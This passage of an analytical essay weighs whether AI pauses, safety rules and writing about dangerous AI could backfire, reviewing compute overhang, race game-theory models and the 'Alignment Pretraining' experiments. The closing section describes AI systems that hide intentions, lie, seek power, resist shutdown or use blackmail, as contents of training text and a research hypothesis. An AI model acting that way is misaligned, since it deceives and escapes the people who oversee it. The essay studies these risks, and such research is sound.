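Slower alignment research would also not be enough to make a pause backfire, because the models wouldn't become more dangerous during the pause, and even modest progress would leave developers better prepared when it ended. For the pause to do harm in this way, research would have to go backwards, or the pause would have to use up time that would have been more useful to researchers later. Belrose claimed that research could go backwards. She thought the early theoretical work might have done more harm than good by spreading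 misleading ideas, including those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction alignment research later took. The long argument that followed did not settle the question.

### Compute overhang

Developers build stronger models by improving their algorithms and by using more computing power. A pause on training might slightly slow progress on algorithms, but factories would keep making chips, leaving an overhang of unused computing power when the pause ended.

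The size of the jump after a pause depends on how fast the available computing power grows in the meantime. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, roughly the recent rate, and companies keep acquiring chips at the same pace during a six-month pause, they could train with √5, or about 2.2, times as much computing power when it ends as when it began. Belrose used a slower-growing measure, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, which doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. The table shows the jump under each assumption.

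| Length of pause | Companies' computing power grows fivefold a year | Spending stays level and chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 1.15 times |
| 1 year | 5 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 25 times | 1.7 times |

The faster rate depends on investors continuing to buy ever more chips that nobody is allowed to use for training. This is plausible for six months, because companies order chips well in advance and can use them to serve customers, but much less plausible for two years. Better algorithms would add to the jump. Barnett cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computing power needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halves about every nine months. At that rate, six months of better algorithms would raise the jump from 2.2 times to the equivalent of about 3.5 times.

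Without a pause, though, companies would have had the same 2.2 times as much computing power on the same date. The pause removes the models they would have built in the meantime. If a company normally trains a new model every six months and skips one, its next model uses five times as much computing power as its last, instead of the usual 2.2 times. Belrose argued that sudden leaps are unlikely by default because extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns. Those diminishing returns would also limit the leap after a pause, so her objection is weak against a six-month pause. It is much stronger against a pause of ten or twenty years, after which, on her figures, better chips alone would provide 16 or 256 times as much computing power for the same money. It would also be stronger if a slightly better model could take over AI research and speed it up.

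The most direct reply is that a pause can cover chips as well as training. Belrose pointed out that most proposals in 2023 did not, and that governments would find chips harder to restrict because consumer electronics and many scientists use them too. Later proposals went further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, would also prohibit the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. Governments could start with the supply chain. According to *AI breakout time*, regulators can trace sales of $400 million chipmaking machines much more easily than sales of $40,000 items, and anyone trying to build such a machine independently would first have to develop the most advanced optics and lasers. Regulators would also need to monitor the chips that companies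 already own.

Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, replied to the overhang objection in the 2023 debate. She accepted that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous, particularly if algorithms kept improving, but she expected the benefit of extra research time to outweigh that danger. She also suggested letting developers use more computing power in small, scheduled steps, so that they could never use the whole stock at once. This would work if governments kept to the schedule. Belrose doubted they would, because she expected the decision to end a pause to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

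A more drastic answer is to destroy the chips that accumulate during a pause. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. If the deal breaks down, computing power built since it began would be destroyed, in one version through kill switches that the rival country controls, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Neither country could then gain a sudden advantage from those chips, though both would keep any better algorithms.

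In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that making data centres easy to destroy does not necessarily make the situation stable. He also thinks the plan neglects countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which would bargain for exemptions and security guarantees.

### Pauses that only some developers join

The other main danger is that a careful developer pauses while a careless one continues. If the nearest rival is four months behind and keeps working at the same speed, a six-month pause would leave it two months ahead. This assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and so advances just as fast during the pause.

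For the United States and China, that assumption is probably wrong. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. On that estimate, the United States would still be ahead after a six-month pause. The one-year estimate is an untested judgement by people who favour slowing down. If Chinese developers are more self-sufficient than it assumes, the margin is smaller.

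The group gives another reason why the leader might not lose its advantage in a pause. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing development while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when the lead matters most.

Losing the lead would not necessarily raise extinction risk either. It would if the rival were less careful, or if fear of the rival led the original leader to cut its own safety work. Many people in the debate assumed that China would be less careful. Belrose made a similar assumption about illegal developers, with better reason, since a company hiding from inspectors cannot easily ask them to check its safety.

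Most advocates reply that they have never asked for a pause by one country or company. Manheim rejected a unilateral pause as firmly as Belrose did, saying it would favour the least responsible developers, and wanted an agreement among many countries. Elmore called for a global moratorium until it was safe to proceed. She later complained that people cited the researcher Carl Shulman as an opponent of pausing in general. Elmore (2025), in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, reported that Shulman had written to clarify that he opposed unilateral pauses, which her organisation, PauseAI, does not advocate. She still partly disagreed with him about those.

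This reply answers the objection to the policy but not the objection to campaigning for it. Belrose claimed that people who campaign for a worldwide pause may end up with a national one. Whether that would be worse than no pause depends on how long it lasted and how large the country's lead was. A government can shorten a national pause if a rival comes too close, and the AI Futures Project relies on this. Belrose saw pressure from rivals as a danger, because a government in a hurry would probably lift every restriction at once.

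### Enforcing a worldwide pause

Barnett, who also took part in the debate, argued that a long worldwide pause would probably need something close to a world government. A country that broke the agreement could become extraordinarily rich, perhaps richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though the temptation to cheat there is much smaller. Enforcement would also become harder each year. On one estimate of the human brain's computing power, it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. As algorithms improved and chips became cheaper, the authorities would have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress the publication of new methods. Barnett thought that only a global police state could plausibly do this for more than a few decades, though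 he called the conclusion uncertain.

Alexander thought the fear of dictatorship was silly. Treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign them or because they don't work, and he expected public support for a ban to disappear once it interfered with people's laptops. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Barnett's post, similarly thought people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lived under closed autocracies and that totalitarian states had been enormously influential in the twentieth century. This shows that totalitarian government is common, but not that a treaty on computer chips would lead to a worldwide totalitarian government.

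If Alexander and Stein-Perlman are right, a weakly enforced pause would usually end early. It would then be useless, or it would backfire because of the overhang.

Manheim pointed to earlier agreements that had done some good without leading to tyranny, such as those on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Belrose answered such comparisons by arguing that AI would be far more useful than anything the world had given up so far, including chemical weapons. Both points seem right, and they suggest that a treaty on AI would be possible but harder to keep than earlier ones. After the debate, Manheim thought a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

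*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely. Countries would reach the final agreement in stages. The drafters concede that the treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is riskier in that respect too.

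A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible* expected much less from any such measure. They thought a strict limit on computing power would make AI development perhaps only two to four times slower, because developers would spread training over many sites and make their methods more efficient. They considered it misleading to call this a pause and doubted that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years. A limit that developers could partly work around would cause less delay than a full pause, but it would also leave a smaller overhang, since developers would use much of what they learned as they went along.

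### Whether a pause would ever end

Barnett was unsure about the merits of a short pause, and his main worry was that it would become a long one. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would impose open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. As evidence, he listed earlier moratoria.

Some of these moratoriums were temporary. In 1974 scientists agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, but they later resumed them. The US government's 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous and its partial 2013 moratorium on genetic screening also ended. Others became lasting bans. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground, and many countries still forbid human cloning and the editing of genes that children would inherit. After the Fukushima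 accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, which became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett added that a technology can be effectively banned without a law against it. It is legal to build nuclear power stations in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly changed since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules.

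These cases show that either outcome is possible, but there are too few of them to say how likely each is. The nuclear tests are a more complicated example than Barnett's list suggests, because the Soviet Union broke the 1958 moratorium in 1961 and the United States then resumed testing. The lasting ban came from a separate treaty. None of the cases is much help in judging overhang, since the biologists did not have large stocks of unused equipment when they resumed work. The only direct experience comes from pauses that AI companies imposed on some of their own training in 2026.

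Barnett had a better argument for expecting AI to follow the permanent cases. If a pause lasts until developers prove their systems are safe, it may last for decades, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. Politicians would also see the overhang growing and become more reluctant to lift the restrictions, which would make the overhang larger.

Manheim partly accepted this but did not object to it. He wanted indefinite restrictions on dangerous systems, with experts relaxing them for particular kinds of AI as evidence of safety accumulated. To prepare for this, he called on every country to pass a law that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying models larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. No such regulator existed by then. Barnett said he had no objection to lasting rules that stopped only dangerous AI, if anyone knew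 how to write them. The two disagreed about whether advanced AI should be presumed dangerous until shown to be safe.

A permanent pause could raise the total risk of extinction, even though AI would not be the cause, if advanced AI would have protected people from other dangers. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought a world without AI had a more than 50 percent chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. These figures are not directly comparable, since the second includes decline. Alexander concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could still help a great deal.

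### When to pause

The best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous, if research is most productive on the strongest models and a country can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. *Pause For Thought* calls this a surgical pause. A leader with a two-year lead would work at full speed until that point and then stop for slightly less than two years. In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a large AI company proposed something similar, in which tests of a model's abilities would trigger the pause. The researcher also warned that public pressure for a pause could lead companies to put their effort into looking good.

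Elmore gave three reasons against waiting. Nobody knows where the dangerous point is. If developers stop just short of it, a single violation could take them past it. And campaigners can't predict how long it will take to win support, so they can't arrange for a pause to begin on a chosen day. All three are persuasive objections to trying to time a pause precisely, but they do not show that 2023 was early enough or that any particular later year is too late.

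The AI Futures Project has tried to define more precisely when strict limits should start. In 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers called for government help to control the pace of development, it published several ways for the US government to slow it. The group is confident that strict limits should start at about the stage it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for reaching this stage range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strict limits would already be clearly worthwhile, while others expect them to make little difference or help slightly. All of them want to try moderate limits now, partly to give officials practice before they need to enforce stricter ones.

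Its simplest proposal is a temporary halt in which companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting version would require them to use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for building better models. Companies could still earn money, and safety researchers would have more resources. The group acknowledges that fixed percentages would mostly delay progress while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is less valuable. It would prefer to have independent assessors limit the risk a company may run each month, but warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could abuse the system.

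Bostrom uses a mathematical model to ask how long people now alive should want to wait. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

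(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If safety research can lower the risk, the question becomes whether to wait another year. In a model of this kind, waiting is worthwhile as long as

r > m₀(1 − x) − m₁

where r is the amount by which the year's research reduces x, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch. Forty remaining years correspond to an m₀ of 2.5 percent, and 1,400 years to an m₁ of about 0.07 percent. If the current risk is 20 percent, another year's wait has to reduce it by at least 1.9 percentage points.

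Bostrom finds that, for many of the values he tries, it is best to move quickly until AI is highly capable and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The delay is usually less than ten years. An early launch makes more sense when safety research is either very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the danger soon falls. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

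The assumption of a constant death rate matters a lot for short delays. The real rate is the 0.7 percent that Barnett used, not 2.5 percent, because most people are not yet old. With the lower figure, a year's wait at a risk of 20 percent has to reduce the risk by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. The model also leaves out future generations, whose existence depends on avoiding extinction. One reader pointed out that it considers only how long people can expect to live. Under the model, a launch that killed 97 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would therefore be just as acceptable as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The deaths that Bostrom counts against waiting, like those Barnett counts, would result from delay but do not make extinction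 more likely.

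## Game-theory models of safety rules that lower safety

Whether a law or a pause backfires often depends on how companies respond to it and to one another. Game theorists model this by specifying what each company can do, what it earns from each outcome and who moves first. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could earn more by changing only its own choice. Unlike 1a3orn's stories, these models require a formula for each payoff.

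### A safety floor on the wrong company

Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled a rule that applies to the companies that adapt a general AI system, and not to the company that builds it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a general-purpose developer, G, makes a model, and a specialist, D, turns it into a product such as a medical screening tool. They act in this order:

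1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for G, for D or for both.
2. G and D agree on how to split the revenue.
3. G decides how safe to make the model, or quits.
4. D decides how much safety to add, or quits.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either has quit, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. G raises it to β₀ and D raises it further, to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is rβ₁, where r is a constant. G receives a share δ and D receives the rest. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. The payoffs are

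G: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

D: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company.

Without a rule, D adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, the point at which a little more safety would cost D as much as it earned. This amount does not depend on what G has done, so every unit of safety that G adds makes the final product one unit safer and earns G a share of the extra revenue. With a floor on D, if G does less, D has to make up the difference. G can then save money, and the product will still be as safe as the law requires, as long as D earns enough to stay in business.

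Laufer and colleagues prove that in any game of this form where both companies receive some of the revenue, there is a floor on D, below the safety the two companies would have reached without any rule, that leads G to cut its investment until final safety falls to the floor. They also prove that a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. They expect the same result for other cost curves that steepen at least as fast as a square. In simulations that added a second quality, performance, they found that a floor could backfire under all three bargaining methods they tried. In one example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the total safety of all three.

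The table shows the one-quality game when r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. The first and last rows are examples from the paper, and the rest were calculated from its formulas.

| Floor on G | Floor on D | G invests | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
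| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.2973 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The formulas also give the exact range of floors that backfire in this case. Suppose that the floor on D is θ, which is below 0.50, and that G invests nothing. D then does all the work and earns θ/2 − θ², which is more than zero, so D stays in business. G earns θ/2 at no cost. This is better for G than the 0.1875 it would get by investing as before if

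θ/2 > 0.1875

or θ > 0.375. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because G prefers to go on investing 0.25. A floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. A floor above 0.50 makes it safer. The harmful range is narrower when G receives less of the revenue. If G received only a tenth, it would run from 0.475 to 0.50.

In the paper's own example of backfire, the floor is 0.49 and the companies can renegotiate the split once they know the rule. They choose the split that gives them the most in total, which raises G's share to about 88 percent. G then invests 0.245, almost as much as before, and final safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

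Renegotiation can also prevent a floor from backfiring. With a floor of 0.38, the companies would earn more in total if they cut G's share to 47 percent. G would then gain slightly more by investing than by leaving the work to D, and final safety would stay at 0.50. By this arithmetic, renegotiation narrows the range of harmful floors to between about 0.44 and 0.50.

A legislator could avoid the problem by setting the floor on specialists at or above what they already achieve, or by putting a floor on G as well. A floor on G alone also can't lower safety in the one-quality game, because D adds the same amount whatever G does. The theorem therefore doesn't count against laws aimed at frontier developers, such as California's SB 53.

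### Regulation as a commitment device

In the last row of the table, the two floors double the safety of the product and leave both companies richer. The companies would not have done this on their own. Suppose they agree that G will invest 0.5 and D will add another 0.5. Once G has invested, D earns 0.25 if it keeps its word and 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. The smaller addition would leave G with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. G can foresee this, so it does not make the investment.

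A law that binds both companies solves the problem because D can no longer go back on the deal. Economists call this a commitment device, meaning a way for people to bind themselves. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies something, there are floors slightly above their unregulated choices that leave both better off. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. This explanation is more flattering to the companies than regulatory capture, but outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, since a company that wants to burden its rivals will also say that everyone needs rules.

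In this example, a floor of 1 on D would raise safety just as much without the floor on G, but G would then invest only 0.29 and D would earn nothing. The floor on G mainly divides the cost more evenly. That could still affect safety in practice, since a specialist with no profit would leave the market if its costs rose even slightly.

### Whether the backfire survives other assumptions

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar chain, with one provider and several competing firms. It finds that a safety floor on the firms' products either changes nothing or increases investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to the simplified costs in their model. Their model also leaves out direct competition between specialists and uses a simpler account of how companies bargain.

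Judging by the formulas, the two models' different results seem to come mainly from their assumptions about costs. In Laufer and colleagues' model, D pays more for each further unit of safety than for the last, so D adds a fixed amount on top of whatever G has done. In Tsoy's model, each further piece of safety training costs a firm the same but helps less than the last, so the firm aims for a fixed total. The firm would make up for any cut by the provider even without a law, so a legal minimum gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

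Researchers could partly settle which model is closer to the truth by observing what specialists do when a developer releases a safer general model. Laufer and colleagues' warning is more plausible if specialists continue with the same safety work, while Tsoy's result is more plausible if they cut their own work by about as much as the developer has added.

Both models assume perfect enforcement, which makes backfire more likely. At a floor of 0.38, G gains only 0.0025 by investing nothing. It will prefer to keep investing if it sees more than about a 4 percent chance that D will ignore the rule without being caught and add only the 0.25 it would have chosen anyway. At a floor of 0.49, that chance would have to be above about 48 percent. Weak enforcement makes backfire rarer in this model, but worse when it happens, because the product's safety could end up at 0.25, below the floor.

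In the model, the companies also know each other's costs exactly, so G knows how much safety work it can leave to D before D quits. A real developer could guess wrong and lose a customer, so it might keep some of the safety work itself.

For extinction risk, the hardest assumption to accept is that safety is a single number. A company that sells medical software can stop a chatbot from giving wrong doses, but it can do little about a model that hides its intentions. If specialists can't reduce a danger at all, G can't leave that work to them, so a floor on specialists gives it no reason to stop. The rule could still increase extinction risk indirectly. For example, G might make cuts across its whole safety budget when its customers take over the everyday problems. Neither model includes this effect. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and deals with smaller failures, such as a travel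 agency's chatbot giving customers unqualified legal advice.

### Punishment, rewards and promises in a race

Companies that build the most capable models compete more directly than G and D do. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which avoids that cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they finish together. A developer that has ignored safety throughout may then suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

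The next table gives the payoffs when unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work. They are calculated from the model's formulas, leaving out the small earnings along the way, and scaled so that a safe developer competing against another safe developer earns 1.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
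| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |

When the chance of disaster is 60 percent, two developers do better if both work safely, but each can gain by working unsafely while the other is careful. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever is earning more, so unsafe work spreads until almost everyone does it. At 20 percent, unsafe work also spreads, but everyone is better off as a result. At 90 percent, the danger is great enough that safe work spreads without any help. The boundaries between these three outcomes are at 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33 and 78 percent here.

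A rule is needed only in the middle range of risk. Han and colleagues consider a safe developer that punishes an unsafe rival, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishment slows both developers. In the middle range, it reduces unsafe work even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. But if it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, safe developers also take over in the low-risk range, where everyone would have earned more by working fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

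Over-regulation in this sense reduces useful innovation but also prevents some disasters, so it isn't a backfire. Rewards, in which a safe developer helps a safe rival go faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, avoid over-regulation. When the risk is low, developers that give such help lose out to safe developers that accept it without giving any, and those in turn lose out to unsafe developers, so fast development still wins. In the middle range, punishment usually works at least as well as rewards, except when rewards are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow down the giver. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medicines.

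In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for an approach that would work at every level of risk. In their model, each developer can promise before the race to work safely, but the promise takes effect only if the rival makes it too. If a developer then breaks its promise, the rival or an outside institution slows it down, but neither punishes a developer that refused to promise.

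This works because a developer that is willing to promise will work unsafely if its rival refuses, so refusing no longer guarantees an easy win over a slower opponent. When the risk is low, developers that refuse to promise and work fast come to dominate. At some intermediate levels of risk, the most successful developers keep their promises and punish those that break theirs. At higher risks, most developers work safely without promising anything. If punishment is weak, however, some developers promise and then cheat.

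The promises that AI companies make differ in important ways from those in the model, where the only possible promise is to be fully safe and everyone can see when a developer has broken it. As Dickens feared, a real company facing penalties might promise less.

The results are also a poor guide to extinction risk, because a disaster in these models destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. This is why unsafe work can count as the best outcome for everyone whenever the chance of disaster is below a third. If the disaster killed everybody, very few people would accept a 30 percent chance of it so that developers could work one and a half times as fast. Most of what counts as over-regulation in the model would then save lives. Voluntary promises would also look much worse, because they let a developer opt out and continue unsafe work.

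### Races in which a catastrophe destroys everyone's gains

In some newer models, all the competitors share the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder stage to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys what all of them have at stake. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on building better AI. Going faster makes a company more likely to win the market and brings the reward sooner, but it also adds to the danger. The company gives that danger too little weight because its own stake is only part of what would be lost.

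In Gan's main scenario, the companies finish in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common rule that holds them all to the same slower pace. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Restraint by one company achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Both sides of the pause debate made a similar point about unilateral pauses.

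Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so in the model they race as fast as before. The audits could still make them do more safety work. But even if every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of the 5 percent in the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. In this model, such an agreement improves safety too little but does not reduce it.

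These percentages are not forecasts. The 75 percent and the 18 months are judgements that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he also reports results for a starting risk of 25 percent. What the model adds is an account of when slowing down would raise the risk. The danger in any month is

[h + k × speed] × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having AI at its current level of capability, k is the danger of each step to a higher level, and S is the amount that researchers have learned about safety. Slower development gives researchers more time to learn before each step, but it also keeps the world at each level for longer.

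If researchers learn nothing in the extra time, slower development can only add danger. Suppose that having advanced AI carries a constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, that new steps add no danger, and that S stays at zero. The chance of catastrophe would be about 16 percent over 18 months and about 50 percent over 69 months. A rule that slowed everyone down that much would greatly increase the risk, even with perfect compliance and no foreign rivals.

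Gan's main scenario gives the opposite result, a large benefit from slowing down, because it assumes that researchers learn quickly. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level by about 64 percent. He chose this rate to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a strict system of risk assessment would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The benefit therefore comes mostly from the model's assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two equal powers such as the United States and China, also takes the rate of safety learning as given and sets it the same for both.

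In the model, Belrose's claim that alignment research stalls during a pause means that this rate would be close to zero. The model can't be used to check whether she is right, but it shows how much depends on the rate. It also shows that her argument needs a second premise, that AI at its existing level would remain dangerous during the pause. If nearly all the danger came from steps to higher levels, a pause with no learning would only postpone it.

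### What developers know about their rivals

Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was that AI companies report what their internal systems can do. Even this rule could lower safety, though it sounds like one of the safest possible. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success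 is as bad to it as a disaster.

The danger depends on what the teams know. For two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these results:

- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is 33 percent.
- If every team knows everyone's capability, the chance is 42 percent.

A team that knows nothing has a one in n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams. Lowering its safety slightly makes it more likely to win, but also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), which equals 1 with the numbers above, so both teams take full precautions.

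When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful, while a weak one cuts precautions to have a chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the danger is greatest in a close race, because a leader with a small lead has to cut its own precautions to stay far enough ahead that the second team gives up trying to overtake it by being reckless. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

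AI companies test their own models all the time, so disclosure rules are better judged by comparing teams that know only their own capability with teams that know everyone's than by considering teams that know nothing. In that comparison, the effect of making capabilities public is smaller and can change direction. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 78 to 67 percent when capabilities become public. Reducing hostility (e) also lowers the risk. In the first example, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster with public information from 42 to about 23 percent.

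In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is far behind gives up. If companies behave more like the players, telling them they are losing could be riskier than the model implies.

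But results from laboratory players may not apply to companies, and language models are no obvious substitute for either. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played this kind of game, in which each unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raises the chance that it will lose all its own earnings. The models followed more extreme strategies than people do.

In other race models, openness helps companies slow down. In Gan's model, companies slow to the pace of the common rule if they publish all their research findings immediately, because none of them can get ahead. He notes that real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals could use what they published. He also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. That makes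 sense if each firm will slow down only while it can see the other doing the same.

These findings are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result. In their model, each team makes a single choice and has no agreement to keep, so it can use information about its rivals only to decide how reckless to be. Companies trying to slow down together can use the same information to check that nobody is cheating. A reporting law is therefore more likely to backfire if it reveals a close race without doing anything to restrain it. The added danger would probably be small where companies already publish their models' test scores, because rivals would learn little new, and larger for unreleased systems, which Kokotajlo most wants companies to report.

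## Experiments on whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI models worse

Writing about dangerous AI might backfire if the models that train on it learn to behave like the AI it describes. The alignment researcher Alex Turner set out this hypothesis, self-fulfilling misalignment, in a March 2025 essay. It applies to films about murderous robots as much as to research papers on deceptive AI. The effect would not depend on how people respond to the writing, whereas laws and pauses backfire through the companies and governments that respond to them.

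### How a model could learn from warnings

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document, from a recipe to a story in which a ship's computer kills the crew. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding it for producing more of them. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

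A base model prompted to act as an AI assistant predicts how an AI assistant would behave. Much of what it has learned about AI comes from descriptions of machines that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. Post-training is meant to replace those expectations with better ones, but it can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

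The problem could grow as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern about models that start to classify themselves as superhuman AI. Most writing about superhuman AI is much darker than writing about chatbots, so such a model might adopt worse expectations than today's models do.

The hypothesis is about what a model expects an AI to do, not what it can work out for itself. A capable model could discover that blackmail might prevent a shutdown even if nobody had ever written a story about it. If a model behaves badly because doing so helps it reach a goal, removing the stories would not solve the problem.

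### Pretraining models on different stories about AI

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers have to pretrain several models from scratch and change only what the text says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That is very small by current standards. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the last 50 billion forming the midtraining stage. The team compared four mixes of text:

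- an unfiltered mix of ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI
- a filtered mix, without the documents that a list of AI-related terms had flagged (about 9 percent of the pretraining text)
- the unfiltered mix plus invented documents about AI systems that misbehave, making up about 1 percent of the total
- the unfiltered mix plus a similar amount of invented documents about AI systems that behave well in the same situations

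Other AI models wrote the invented documents in the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries.

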